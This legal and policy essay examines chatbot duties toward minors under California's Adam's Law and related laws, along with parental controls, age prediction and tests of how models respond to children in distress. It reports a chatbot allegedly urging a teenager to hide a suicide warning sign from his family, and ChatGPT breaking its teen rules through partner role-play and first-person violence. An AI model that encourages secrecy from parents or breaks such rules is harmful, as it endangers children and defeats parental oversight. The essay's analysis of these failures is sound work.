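Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September 2026. Newsom said of the engineering behind online products that "[p]arents can't compete" (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

Under the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the company must apply certain default settings for users under 18, and only a parent can change them. The defaults must turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though some memory is allowed from age 16. They must also limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place.

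The law is therefore written on the assumption that many parents will do nothing, and it protects their children by default. An ordinary warning would leave those children as exposed as before. The company must also promote the controls to parents through reminders and tutorials, and every two years it must test with parents and children whether people can find and use the safety features. These duties would make it hard for a company that buried its settings in a menu to blame a parent for missing them.

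Parents have no such choice about how the chatbot behaves. The company must take reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards a child, including:

- encouraging self-harm, disordered eating or drug use
- discouraging the child from taking a health or safety worry to a suitable adult
- simulating romantic interest
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
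- helping the child to get round parental controls or hide their use

Under the law, a parent can allow a child a third hour with the chatbot, but no parental setting can permit the chatbot to tell the child to keep secrets from the parent.

Under the final text of the crisis rules, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must do at least one of the following: notify a parent whose account is linked, unless that would risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. A company could therefore comply without telling a parent before the child is hurt, although Lecher reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat. If the company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records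 for at least three years.

A child harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages, and a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, so a negligent violation that affected 1,000 children could cost $5 million.

Earlier drafts included punitive damages and an express duty to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of the listed harms to minors, but legislators removed both, as the successive versions published by CalMatters (2026) show. That deletion would give a developer only a weak argument that the legislature wanted no general duty, because the final law, like SB 243, preserves duties under other law.

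For AI toys, the law's duties would normally fall on the toy company, because they apply to whoever makes the chatbot available to users in California. A developer that only supplies the model may have no duties under this statute, and companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no independent safety audit before 2032. The company with the least experience of AI may therefore have the main duties and no outside check on how it carries them out.

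New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, mainly regulates the chatbot's behavior. From 1 January 2027, it will ban companion chatbots from using a dozen "unsafe" features with users under 18. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, lists several from the bill, including suggesting that the chatbot is human, implying that it has a relationship with the user, and flattery. Parents can do little to prevent any of these. According to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026), the state attorney general can sue, and penalties could include damages and shutting the chatbot down. Washington, Oregon and Colorado also passed chatbot laws in 2026.

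In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on protecting minors under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. They treat parental controls as a complement to safe design and protective defaults, so a platform cannot rely on the controls alone. The guidelines are not binding. They cover platforms such as social networks, so they are easier to apply to a chatbot inside a social media app than to a standalone one.

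### Bills to keep minors out

California nearly enacted a much stricter law in 2025. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have prohibited companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-harm. A company could hardly promise that a chatbot would never behave in these ways. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it might stop minors from using AI altogether.

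Adam's Law keeps much of the vetoed bill's list but requires only "reasonable measures". This is close to the ordinary standard in negligence, and a company that took good precautions would not break the law just because one of them failed. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the vetoed bill, coauthored Adam's Law.

The federal GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. Public Knowledge argued that the bill's original definition of an AI companion was broad enough to cover almost any chatbot. Under a ban like this, a company that gave a fourteen-year-old access could not defend itself by showing that a parent had agreed.

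Congress had not enacted a ban or a general duty by December 2026. The House passed a package of children's online safety measures on 29 June, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reported that differences with the Senate left its future unclear. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills, including proposals on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that several senators had called the House package "toothless". News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes a proposal from other senators to combine parental safeguards with bans on particular behaviour, such as romantic conversations with children.

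As of 30 November, no federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it, according to *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for such a law.

### When obeying a statute is a defence

In most American states, a company can use its compliance with a safety statute as evidence that it was careful, but a jury may still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. The third Restatement takes the same approach to product defects. That is why the maker of the wooden block on which Matthew Metzgar choked could still face a trial even though the block had passed the federal size test. Some states give compliance more weight. Tennessee, for example, presumes that a product is not unreasonably dangerous if it met the government standards for its design or warnings, but a claimant can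 rebut that presumption.

The change from SB 243 to Adam's Law shows why a statute may set only a minimum standard of care. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's three-hour break reminder, apparently from 1 January 2027, but the new time limits and reminders don't start until 1 July. A company that switched off its reminders for those six months might not violate any statute. A jury could still find it careless, because the risk to a child would be the same before July as after.

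Breaking a statute usually affects a negligence case more than obeying one does. California presumes that a company was negligent if it broke a law, the violation caused the injury, and the law was meant to protect that kind of person from that kind of harm. A company that let a child chat for five hours when no parent had changed the two-hour limit would find it very hard to defend itself. But the family would still have to prove causation, and leaving out a line about suitability for "some minors" might not have contributed to the injury.

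If a parent had lifted the limit, the company would have a stronger argument for shared fault than if the parent had only left an email unread, because the parent would have made a decision about a specific safeguard. The strength of that argument would depend on whether the company had explained the reason for the limit, such as that safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations. The parent's decision would not be a defense to a claim that the company had failed to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

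Compliance becomes a complete defence mainly when federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state law. Congress did this for some claims about childhood vaccines. Whether a federal statute blocks tort claims depends largely on its wording. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a federal ban on differing state boat safety laws and regulations did not block tort claims. In 2008 it held that a ban on differing state "requirements" for medical devices did block many such claims. A short phrase in a future chatbot statute could therefore decide whether an injured child can sue.

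President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and a December 2025 executive order called for federal legislation to override state AI laws, except those on child safety. An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute or abolish a tort claim, so both remain available to families for now.

### Objections to a statutory duty

Rules for minors require companies to find out who is a minor, which reduces users' privacy. California's proposed regulations, which will probably apply to chatbots that people use through a browser, would let companies estimate age from a user's face or check government identification, but not accept a user's own statement of age. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts age verification among the ineffective ideas that legislators have borrowed from social media laws.

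Supporters can answer that an age check need not reveal much. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York will require companies to offer a method that doesn't use government identification and to delete the age data afterwards. California also lets a company skip age checks if it protects every user as a minor. That is a good answer in principle, but adults would then face the two-hour daily limit until the company knew they were adults, so most large companies will presumably prefer to check.

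Another objection is that broad limits cut teenagers off from information. A boy whose father hits him may want to ask a chatbot what to do before he tells anyone. Public Knowledge worries about losing the educational and expressive value of AI, and prefers a separate, safer version for minors. Adam's Law partly meets this concern, because its list of banned behaviour does not prevent a chatbot from giving age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying. OpenAI supported the law and praised it for preserving access to useful tools.

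But a cautious company might train its chatbot to avoid any emotional subject, because it is hard to distinguish comforting a child from encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot. Regulators could reduce this risk by publishing examples of acceptable replies.

The most serious objection is that liability will lead companies to exclude minors. Character.AI announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. Adam's Law may add to the incentive to exclude them. A company that admits children must assess risks, pay for audits and prevent all 14 kinds of behaviour, while one that excludes them has to do little more than check ages and publish its method. Teenagers who lose access to a well-designed chatbot may look for a worse one.

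Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge, but treats this as a reason for a legal duty on the whole industry. Companies can quietly withdraw voluntary protections, and companies with safeguards lose users to those without them. A general duty would apply to both, and it would require precautions against foreseeable harm, not perfect safety. This argument is convincing for companies that a state can find and sue, but much less so for a small foreign app or a model that a teenager runs on a home computer.

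Ambrose would put more weight on parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms, partly because nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork of rules. Few supporters of a statutory duty object to parental controls, and Adam's Law requires them. The supporters disagree with Ambrose mainly about how much protection a child has when nobody uses the controls.

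## What parents can know about and stop

A developer that relies on a parent assumes the parent knows about the child's chatbot use, can tell when something has gone wrong, and can stop it. Recent surveys suggest most parents of teenagers know or suspect that their children use chatbots, but many have little idea what the conversations are about. Parental controls give parents a fair amount of power over when a child can use a chatbot, but much less over what it says.

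### How many parents know

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. It found that 86 per cent used AI in some form and 24 per cent used it every day. Those figures include the AI summaries above search results, which a child may hardly notice, so the figures for chatbots are more useful here. Two-thirds of the children had used a chatbot, including 58 per cent of 9- to 12-year-olds, 71 per cent of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77 per cent of those aged 16 or 17.

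*What parents say about their teen’s AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in September and October 2025. It found that 64 per cent of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51 per cent of the parents said their teenager did. Another 18 per cent of the parents said their teenager didn't, and about three in ten weren't sure.

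The 13-point gap between parents and teenagers means that at least 13 out of every 64 teenagers who used chatbots, or about one in five, had a parent who did not know. The share is higher if some parents said yes about a teenager who doesn't use chatbots.

Both surveys may also overstate how much parents know. *The Common Sense Media Census* (SSRS, 2026) recruited children through parents on SSRS's survey panel, and Pew recruited teenagers in a similar way. Parents who join a panel and let their child take part may be more attentive than most, and a child who thinks a parent might see the answers may leave things out.

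Pew Research Center (2026) found that 55 per cent of parents had heard a lot about chatbots and 41 per cent a little. Those figures would be weak evidence for a developer's argument that parents already understand the product, because a mother can know what ChatGPT is without knowing that her daughter uses it or that its safeguards may weaken in a long conversation.

Just over half of the parents in the Pew survey said they had talked to their teenager about chatbots, and 56 per cent of the children in the Common Sense Media survey said a parent had talked to them about using AI safely. Even among children who used AI, 41 per cent had never had that conversation. A developer that expects parents to pass on its warnings is therefore relying on conversations that many families have not had.

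### What children tell a chatbot, and what they tell an adult

About eight in ten parents in the Pew survey would let their teenager search for information with a chatbot, but only 18 per cent were comfortable with a teenager getting emotional support or advice from one. In the Common Sense Media survey, 37 per cent of the children who used AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, rising to 48 per cent at ages 16 and 17. The two surveys asked different questions of different age groups, so their figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that many teenagers use chatbots in a way their parents would not approve of.

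Only 13 per cent of the children who used AI discussed their feelings with it at least once a week. Of all the children, 56 per cent said they would talk first to a trusted adult about a personal problem, 32 per cent to a friend, and 5 per cent to a chatbot. So for most children, an adult still has a good chance of hearing about a problem.

The children at greatest risk may be less likely to turn to their parents first. Among children who often felt lonely, 14 per cent would go to a chatbot first, compared with 3 per cent of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The survey can't establish whether loneliness leads children to chatbots or chatbots make them lonelier. Either way, children are least likely to confide in their parents in the cases where a developer that relies on their doing so most needs it to happen.

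Europeans gave similar answers in early 2026. Insurance Journal's *Young Europeans Turn to AI Chatbots for Emotional Support, Survey Shows* (2026) reports that nearly half of the 11- to 25-year-olds polled in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot. Sixty-one per cent found it easy to discuss their problems with their parents, which presumably leaves 39 per cent who did not. The sample included many adults, so the survey is weaker evidence about children.

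Children often keep quiet even when they know something was wrong. Of the 823 chatbot users in the American survey, 17 per cent said a chatbot had shown or told them something that wasn't OK or wasn't meant for someone their age. A third of these children told a trusted adult the last time it happened, 53 per cent did not, and the rest preferred not to answer. The percentages are rough because the group was only about 140 children, and some of the incidents may have been trivial. But if most children don't report a reply they recognise as wrong, they are even less likely to report one they found comforting.

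A parent might still notice a change in the child's behaviour, as Sewell Setzer's parents did. Adam Raine's parents say they had no such clue. In *Questions for the Record*, his father told US senators that the family had thought ChatGPT was simply a homework helper, and that Adam's friends at first took the news of his death for a prank. According to his father, Adam told ChatGPT that he wanted to leave out something his family would see, so that someone would try to stop him, and ChatGPT asked him not to. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. If a jury accepts his father's account, the product helped to hide the one sign that his parents would certainly have understood. Mathias Habib's father had even less warning, because he saw only that his son had a new interest in philosophy.

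Raine also wrote that his family would never have let Adam use ChatGPT if they had received any warning. His statement is useful evidence of causation, but a jury would have to allow for hindsight, as the California court did with Michelle Himes's testimony about her treatment.

### From an invitation to an alert

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, five months after Adam died. A mother who wants to use them to supervise her fourteen-year-old son has to send him an invitation by text or email, and they take effect only once he accepts. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, he can unlink the accounts at any time, though she will be notified if he does. He can link to only one parent at a time, so if his parents live apart, the other one gets no alerts.

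Linking the accounts adds safeguards against graphic content, viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. The mother can also turn off features such as voice conversations, image generation and ChatGPT's memory of what her son has told it, and he cannot turn them back on while the accounts are linked. In most places, memory stays on unless she turns it off. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require memory to be off by default for a boy of his age in California.

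A parent can set quiet hours, during which her child can't use ChatGPT. OpenAI leaves these off until the parent chooses the times. Its list of settings includes no daily time limit, so a child whose quiet hours start at 10 p.m. could talk to ChatGPT from the end of school until then.

The alerts, by contrast, depend on what the boy says. OpenAI's system looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and specially trained staff review the case. If they find a serious concern, OpenAI contacts the mother by email, text message or a notification on her phone. It also alerts her to possible eating disorders, again after a review, and notifies her if it closes a linked account over conversations about acts of violence.

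An alert briefly describes the type of concern and may include advice or links to support. It does not include any of the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff will not provide a transcript on request. OpenAI advises parents to ask about the child's immediate safety, listen without judgement, and help the child reach a professional, a crisis line or someone they trust. The parent has to do this without knowing what the child said or what ChatGPT answered.

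An alert like this is a much better warning than a general email, but the system has weaknesses at almost every stage. OpenAI says that alerts may take a few hours to start working after accounts are linked, are not real-time monitoring, and may miss some concerns. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, only on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have finished before the controls were fully active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The testers said that some accounts had been linked long enough.

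Human review should reduce false alarms, but it takes time. In its launch announcement, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes alert a parent when there was no real danger, and considered this better than staying silent. CHILD USA, a child protection group, expects companies' compliance to be judged partly by how quickly they detect a danger and alert someone, and argues that delays of hours or days will be indefensible.

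Children can also get round the controls. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that people can bypass its safeguards if they try, and Raine cites a *Washington Post* columnist who bypassed the new controls within minutes. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which children regularly bypassed restrictions on other technology. A developer that knows this can't treat a linked account as proof that the parent has control.

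Google emphasizes access controls more than alerts, letting parents decide through Family Link whether a child can use Gemini. Apple and Microsoft also let parents block AI features on a child's device. Driscoll and colleagues describe most of these tools as coarse-grained because they determine whether, when and where a child can use AI. Turning Gemini off completely removes the risk from Gemini, but a parent who leaves it on for homework has much less influence over what happens when the child uses it.

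### Sixty-three children in a thousand

An alert protects a child only if the parent has linked the account, the developer detects the danger, the parent reads the alert in time, and the parent's response works. The chance that all four happen is the product of the chances of each one, given that the earlier ones have happened.

The values in this example are invented. Suppose that 30 per cent of children who get into a dangerous conversation have a linked account, the developer detects 70 per cent of the dangers on those accounts, parents read half of the alerts in time, and 60 per cent of their responses work:

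0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.063

The alerts would protect about 6 per cent of the children. The table shows the calculation step by step for 1,000 children, and then again as if every account were linked.

| Step | Chance of success | Children remaining | Children remaining if every account is linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent has linked the account | 0.3 | 300 | 1,000 |
| The developer detects the danger | 0.7 | 210 | 700 |
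| The parent reads the alert in time | 0.5 | 105 | 350 |
| The parent's response works | 0.6 | 63 | 210 |

With these values, universal linking would protect more children than any other single improvement, raising the number from 63 to 210 out of 1,000. Perfect detection alone would raise it to 90, perfectly effective responses to 105, and getting every alert read in time to 126. Even with universal linking, the alerts would not protect 790 children.

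The developer knows how many of its teenage accounts have a linked parent, and families could ask for that figure in a lawsuit. If a company's records showed that seven in ten teenagers had no linked parent, it could hardly claim that it had reasonably relied on alerts to protect them. OpenAI released its first report on teenage use in October 2026. The figures Geo News published from it cover time spent and break reminders, but not how many teenagers have linked accounts.

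The calculation leaves out several things, some of which favour the developer. Linking an account also turns on content safeguards, which may prevent a dangerous conversation from starting. A parent, friend or teacher may notice a problem without an alert. And a danger that develops over months may give a parent several chances to step in. Under the example's values, a linked parent has a 21 per cent chance of succeeding each time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6). With five independent chances, the parent would succeed at least once in about 69 per cent of cases.

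Missed warnings are unlikely to be independent of one another. A father who missed the first alert because he never checks that email account will probably miss the next four, and a system that failed to recognise one child's way of talking about self-harm may keep missing it.

The figure for universal linking is also probably too high, because parents who choose to link an account are likely to be more attentive than those who don't. If the newly linked parents read only a quarter of their alerts in time and everything else stayed the same, they would protect about 74 of their 700 children, and the total would be 137 instead of 210.

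False alarms could lower it further. Suppose 1,000 of a million linked teenagers are in serious danger in a given month. The developer detects 700 of them but also wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others, which adds nearly 5,000 false alarms. Only about one alert in eight would then be correct. Parents who have had two false alarms may take a third alert less seriously. Human review can reduce false alarms, but every extra check delays the correct alerts.

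The calculation also doesn't count children who move to a different chatbot. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that teenagers may do this, citing the popularity of companion chatbots that offer romantic or sexual roleplay. A developer isn't responsible for what another company's chatbot does, but a parent who receives no alerts from ChatGPT may wrongly conclude that nothing is happening.

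These percentages are averages and don't decide an individual case. If a mother received a clear alert, the first two steps had already succeeded for her son, and a jury would consider what she did next. The average matters more to a design claim, which depends on how much harm remains after parents have done what they can. If alerts prevent 6 per cent of the harm, a safer design could still reduce the other 94 per cent. In the lighter example, a warning that prevented a third of the fires did not excuse leaving out a 3-cent device, so an alert that prevents far less is an even weaker excuse for leaving out a cheap change to the model.

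### What parents asked to see and control

Driscoll and colleagues interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18 about what they would want from better controls. They showed each parent 12 short exchanges between a child and a chatbot. A language model had written the exchanges, and four other parents had helped check that they were realistic. Most looked harmless. In one, a child asked, "Can I climb on the roof to see the stars better?" Parents worried that the child might not understand the danger, and that a reply could seem helpful while undermining how they taught safety at home.

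Many of their concerns were about a chatbot that missed the point of a question, for example by not asking what the child meant or not addressing the underlying problem. They wanted it to:

- refuse some requests and explain why
- ask about unclear intentions and stress important points
- correct misunderstandings
- use language and ideas suited to the child's age
- send the child to a person when that would be better

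A parent can't do any of these things from a settings page, because they all have to happen during the conversation. Much of what parents told the researchers they wanted to control was the chatbot's replies. A developer that points to its settings is offering parents something useful, but not the main thing these parents asked for.

Most of the parents also wanted a real-time alert, such as a text message, when a child asked about a sensitive or worrying subject. Such alerts would go well beyond OpenAI's, which cover a few serious dangers and usually follow a human review, and would produce many more false alarms. Parents differed over how involved they wanted to be and how much of a conversation they wanted to read, so no single setting would suit every family.

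The study is too small to estimate how common these views are. Each exchange was a single question and answer, so the study can't show how parents would react to a conversation that became dangerous over several weeks. Parents who say in an interview that they want alerts also might not read them at work. Still, the study is some evidence against the idea that parents ignore the available controls because they don't care, and some may want controls they haven't been given.

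### A six-year-old, a school lesson and a fourteen-year-old at night

A parent can supervise a six-year-old quite well if the child uses a storytelling app on the family tablet in the kitchen. The parent chose the app, can hear most of what happens, and can end the session by picking up the tablet. A specific warning is useful here because the parent can act on it immediately. If the developer warned that the app sometimes introduces frightening or sexual subjects, and the parent heard one come up but let the child continue, a jury might reasonably assign much of the fault to the parent.

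That depends on the tablet staying in the kitchen. Few parents can listen to every word, and Judge Becker argued in the toy block case that nobody should expect them to watch a small child constantly. Shared devices also become less common as children grow. Among the 9- to 12-year-olds in the Common Sense Media survey who used AI, 37 per cent used a shared family device, but 64 per cent used their own.

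During a school lesson, the parent is usually at work and can't do anything about the conversation, but the teacher can choose the chatbot, set the task and end the session when the lesson is over. This works well for keeping a class on the subject, but less well for noticing that one pupil out of thirty has started writing about something private. Among the children who used AI, 44 per cent did so on a school computer or tablet, and one child told the researchers that adults "don't know that I use it in school often." While 73 per cent of all the children said their school had told them what they could use AI for in schoolwork, only 56 per cent said it had discussed how to use AI safely.

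During lessons, then, a developer has to rely on the teacher, and it gains very little from having warned the pupils' parents.

Supervision is weakest for a fourteen-year-old alone at night. Of the 13- to 15-year-olds who used AI, 83 per cent did so on their own device, and at two in the morning their parents are normally asleep. An alert sent at that hour might go unread until morning. Quiet hours work much better because they block the linked account without anyone watching it. A parent can also keep the phone downstairs. Either step may protect many children, and a developer can reasonably encourage both. But quiet hours apply only to ChatGPT, and a determined teenager may find the phone, as Sewell did.

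OpenAI can point out that most teenagers don't use ChatGPT in this way. According to OpenAI figures reported by Geo News, teenagers use it for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2 per cent use it for more than three hours at a stretch. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. These figures suggest that many families have no serious problem to supervise, but they are much weaker evidence about the children most likely to be hurt, who may be among the 2 per cent, or up to 20,000 in every million teenagers.

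Closer surveillance is not necessarily better parenting at this age. Driscoll and colleagues cite research in which heavy reliance on restrictions left children less able to manage risks as they grew older, while more successful approaches helped them learn to control their own use. A mother who gives her fourteen-year-old some privacy is therefore not careless. A law requiring her to read every message would penalise her for doing what many experts would recommend.

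### When the parent is the danger

Alerting a parent could endanger some children, although the discussion so far has assumed that it helps. Suppose a fifteen-year-old boy whose account is linked to his father's tells a chatbot that he wants to die because his father beats him. An alert would leave out the conversation but reveal that the developer had found a serious self-harm concern. The advice to listen without judgement is good for most parents, but this father might demand to know what his son had said. A girl hiding a relationship that her family would punish could face a similar danger, even if the alert didn't mention the relationship.

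The boy could unlink the accounts, but his father would get a notification. An abused child can therefore escape the link, but doing so may attract the parent's attention. Other teenagers can also unlink, and so lose alerts that might have saved them. Since the boy can link to only one parent, his mother would hear nothing from OpenAI.

Adam's Law makes an exception to parental alerts for cases like this, but OpenAI's help page on parental controls doesn't mention one. OpenAI's reviewers might recognise the danger if the boy had described the beatings, but a child who is afraid of a parent may not tell a chatbot why.

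A rule that sent every alert to a parent could also discourage children from asking for help. Some teenagers talk to a chatbot because they can't talk to their parents, and they may stop if they learn that it will alert them. This is a reason to choose the recipient carefully and to tell teenagers in advance what the developer will share, but it doesn't justify telling nobody when a child's life is at risk.

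The developer can't treat the father as a suitable person to warn if the boy has already told its chatbot about the beatings.

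## Which safeguards have to be in the model's behaviour

A boy whose father beats him can't safely rely on settings and alerts that go through his father, so he depends on how the chatbot replies. To make a chatbot reply differently to minors, a developer has to work out which users are minors, write rules for replying to them, train the model to follow those rules, and watch for conversations that are going wrong. Recent tests have found failures at each step.

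### Working out who is a child

ChatGPT asks new users for their age, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that testers were never asked to prove theirs. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out age prediction, which estimates from a user's behaviour whether they are a minor. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the signals include the topics people discuss, when they are active and how long the account has existed. If the system predicts that a user is under 18, it switches on ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that OpenAI launched in August 2026. Adults misjudged as minors can have these removed by sending a live selfie or a government ID to an outside company, Persona, which deletes the selfie or ID within seven days.

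OpenAI's age-detection system has mistaken minors for adults and adults for minors. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says *The Wall Street Journal* found that the system had at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so that error rate could leave as many as 12 million of them in the adult version. OpenAI replied that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in teen mode and thought that proving their age invaded their privacy.

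Unless its age predictions improve, a developer can miss fewer teenagers only by wrongly restricting more adults, and vice versa. Suppose a service has 100 million teenage users and 900 million adults. A lenient system misses 12 per cent of the teenagers and wrongly restricts 2 per cent of the adults, while a cautious one misses 5 per cent and restricts 10 per cent. Switching to the cautious system protects 7 million more teenagers but restricts 72 million more adults, or about ten adults for every teenager. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the adults lose, which is a lot if teen mode refuses a wide range of subjects. A cautious default is much easier to justify if teen mode restricts only a few things and most adults hardly notice.

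When OpenAI announced the system, it promised to use the under-18 version if it wasn't confident of someone's age. The Institute tested this with accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, its testers sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework and starting puberty, and sometimes said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged their age in its replies but never moved them to the teen version. Fried reports in *Not safe for kids* (2026) that, according to OpenAI, the system deliberately waits for several signals and can take up to two weeks, and users get some weaker protections in the meantime.

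The test was therefore too short to show that age prediction never works. But two weeks is a long time for a child in danger, and a user who registered as 19 and then says she is 13 seems to be the kind of uncertain case the default was meant for. The model can react much faster than the account. A developer could train it to follow the under-18 rules as soon as a user claims to be a child, and an adult who was joking would lose very little.

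### Rules, training and classifiers

OpenAI's published Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. Its principles for under-18s call for extra care with subjects such as self-harm, romantic role-play, disordered eating and "requests to keep secrets about unsafe behavior". The version that accompanied ChatGPT for Teens also bars the model from suggesting that it has feelings for a young user, and from first-person sexual or violent role-play, even if it is not graphic.

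A written rule has no effect until the developer gets the model to follow it. In training, people or other models typically grade sample replies against the rules, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly graded replies more likely. A model trained this way may still break a rule in situations unlike those in its training. ChatGPT for Teens runs on OpenAI's ordinary model, so OpenAI also has to tell the model when the user is a teenager.

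The Institute found that ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, but when a tester asked "Are you cheating on me?", it answered as if it were the tester's partner. When another tester asked it to act out a shooting at a carnival, it promised to keep the violence non-graphic but then narrated the scene in the first person, which the rules forbid.

Developers also use classifiers, programs that score messages for signs of danger. A high score can block a reply, display a crisis line or start a review. But a classifier that scores each message separately may miss a danger that builds up slowly. Suppose one user in 100 is in serious distress, and each of five remarks is three times as likely to come from a distressed user as from anyone else. A user who makes one of these remarks has only about a 3 per cent chance of being in distress. For a user who makes all five, the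 odds rise from 1:99 to 243:99 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 243), which is a probability of 71 per cent.

That figure is probably too high, since poor sleep and a poor appetite often go together for ordinary reasons such as exams or flu. Still, a system that looks at the whole conversation has much more evidence to use. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which the best moderation system missed roughly one in three risky exchanges between young people and AI.

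A more sensitive classifier will also flag more children who are fine. The harm from these false alarms depends on what the flag triggers. Asking a tired pupil how she is doing does little harm, whereas a message to her mother at work could start a row. A developer can therefore let the model ask a question on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence before it alerts anyone.

When another company offers the product, that company may have to run some of these safeguards itself. OpenAI publishes teen safety policies for other companies to use with a safeguard model. These policies could help a company that makes a talking teddy bear, but only if the company adopts them and checks that they work in the finished toy.

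### Do models notice a child in trouble?

The November 2026 study by Peart and colleagues compared how models handled signs of distress in a single message with how they handled the same signs spread over a conversation. It found large differences between models. The scripted user sent 21 messages asking for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and the scattered signs appeared in every fifth message. Mental health support workers set a standard for each of nine scenarios, and a language model graded more than 7,400 conversations against those standards. One of the researchers checked 80 of the grades and agreed closely with them.

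| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Most of the weaker models look less bad in the last column, because they often suggested getting support but did so too gently. Grok 4.3 is an exception, as it didn't acknowledge the distress at all in 57 per cent of the conversations with the signs spread out. The support workers hardly lowered their expectations for those conversations, so they would apparently have expected a human helper to notice the signs.

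These results don't establish how the products treat children. The script imitated a young person's informal style but wasn't written for a minor, and the tests left out the instructions, classifiers and memory that companies add. The gap between models could still help a family that alleges a design defect. Such a family generally has to show that a safer design was feasible, as Roberto Martinez did by pointing to the stronger tyre beads that Goodrich's competitors used. If one company's model responds well to scattered signs 87 per cent of the time, a competitor whose model does so 3 per cent of the time will find it harder to argue that nobody could do better.

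The Institute's rating of ChatGPT for Teens, published on 7 October 2026, tested the actual product. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after it. They used 390 different prompts about mental health, and child psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of these called for a referral to a crisis line or other help. The results were mixed:

| Share of replies to the 201 serious prompts | Before launch | After launch |
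|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a hotline, a professional or another medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 88 to 77 per cent on suicide and self-harm, where a hotline matters most, and from 63 to 3 per cent on depression. But ChatGPT generally did not give harmful instructions, and it began naming a hotline much more often when users mentioned drugs. It also referred users to help in response to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that didn't call for it. A teenager who sees crisis messages every time she complains about concentrating may stop reading them.

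The Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was safe. OpenAI said the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work. It objected that parental controls weren't yet active, which is a reasonable response to the findings about alerts. But the inactive controls don't explain the missing referrals, because the teen version is supposed to work without a linked parent.

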